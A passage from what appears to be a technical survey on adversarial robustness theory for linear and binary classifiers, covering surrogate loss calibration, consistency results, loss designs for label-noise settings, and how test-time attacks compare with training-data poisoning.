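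Calibration doesn't guarantee much for linear classifiers, though. Long and Servedio's 2021 data set has no label noise, so the hinge loss is calibrated there. But with the weight vector fixed at length 1, the linear classifier that minimizes the hinge loss still misclassifies half of the examples before an attacker alters any inputs.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives stronger guarantees for unrestricted classifiers. When the inputs have a continuous density, a calibrated convex loss is consistent exactly when at least one of the most damaging attacks leaves no appreciable share of inputs with evenly split labels. Suppose each class is Gaussian in one feature, with means at 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move each input by up to r. The best attack moves each class towards the other by r. If r is below 0.5, the two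 attacked classes are equally likely at only one point, so the convex loss is consistent. At r = 0.5 the classes coincide, so both labels are equally likely at every input and the guarantee no longer holds.

Frank also bounds how quickly the worst-case error falls as training improves. Suppose two groups of inputs lie at least 2r apart, and labels in each group are correct with probability 3/4. If the expected worst-case hinge loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the worst-case error is within about 5.2 percentage points of its own minimum. Frank calls the distribution with both classes on one ball "fairly atypical".

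Montasser and colleagues prove a result for linear classifiers themselves. They assume that a linear rule keeps all inputs at least γ from its boundary, and that each label then flips with probability ρ. Their loss has two slopes:

- (1 - λ)(1 - t/γ) when t is at most γ;
- λ(1 - t/γ) when t is larger, which makes the loss negative.

This is the LeakyReLU loss from the third section with its corner moved from zero to γ. As before, λ is slightly above the flip rate, so using the loss requires knowing that rate. Minimising the loss over w of length at most 1 gives a worst-case error of at most ρ + ε against an attacker who can move inputs by γ/2. The method runs in polynomial time, and Montasser and colleagues can raise γ/2 to cγ for any fixed c < 1. This does not contradict the theorem that no convex loss is calibrated, because random flips at a rate below one half never split the labels evenly.

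### Tampering before and after training

The twenty-example data set from the second section shows that one kind of robustness implies little about the other. On the clean data, the hinge loss puts the boundary at distance 1 from every example, and no classifier can do better against an attacker who moves inputs after training. Yet moving one training example to x = 39 made the hinge learner misclassify all ten original positives. The calibration theorem is not evidence that convex losses are vulnerable to poisoning, because it depends on inputs with ambiguous labels. The poisoning attack relied on one distant example and worked even though every clean label was certain.

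Shifting a ramp loss removes its symmetry, so the theorem on random label flips no longer covers it. The shifted loss still has a cap, however, so the counting argument from the second section covers both attacks. Suppose some w of length 1 keeps every clean training example at least r + s from the boundary. The learner considers only w of length 1 and uses a ramp that equals 1 up to t = r and falls to zero at t = r + s. Every example open to attack after training then has a loss of 1, which is also the cap. If an attacker replaces *a* training examples and the learner finds the global minimum, at most 2*a* of the original examples are open to attack after training.

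*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) proves guarantees for gradient-based training when labels are noisy and an attacker also moves inputs after training. It assumes well-behaved inputs like those in the fifth section, and defines opt as the lowest worst-case error of any linear classifier. Training on worst-case inputs reaches an error of about √opt with a convex loss, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a constant times opt with a sigmoid loss. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the convex loss is worse. But when r is zero, the attacker can't move inputs, and the problem becomes the one for which Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a gap between the two kinds of loss.

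The guarantees weaken if the attacker can change every feature by up to r. With 10,000 features and opt at 0.01%, the bound is 0.1% for the sigmoid loss and 11% for a convex loss, ignoring constants and logarithms.
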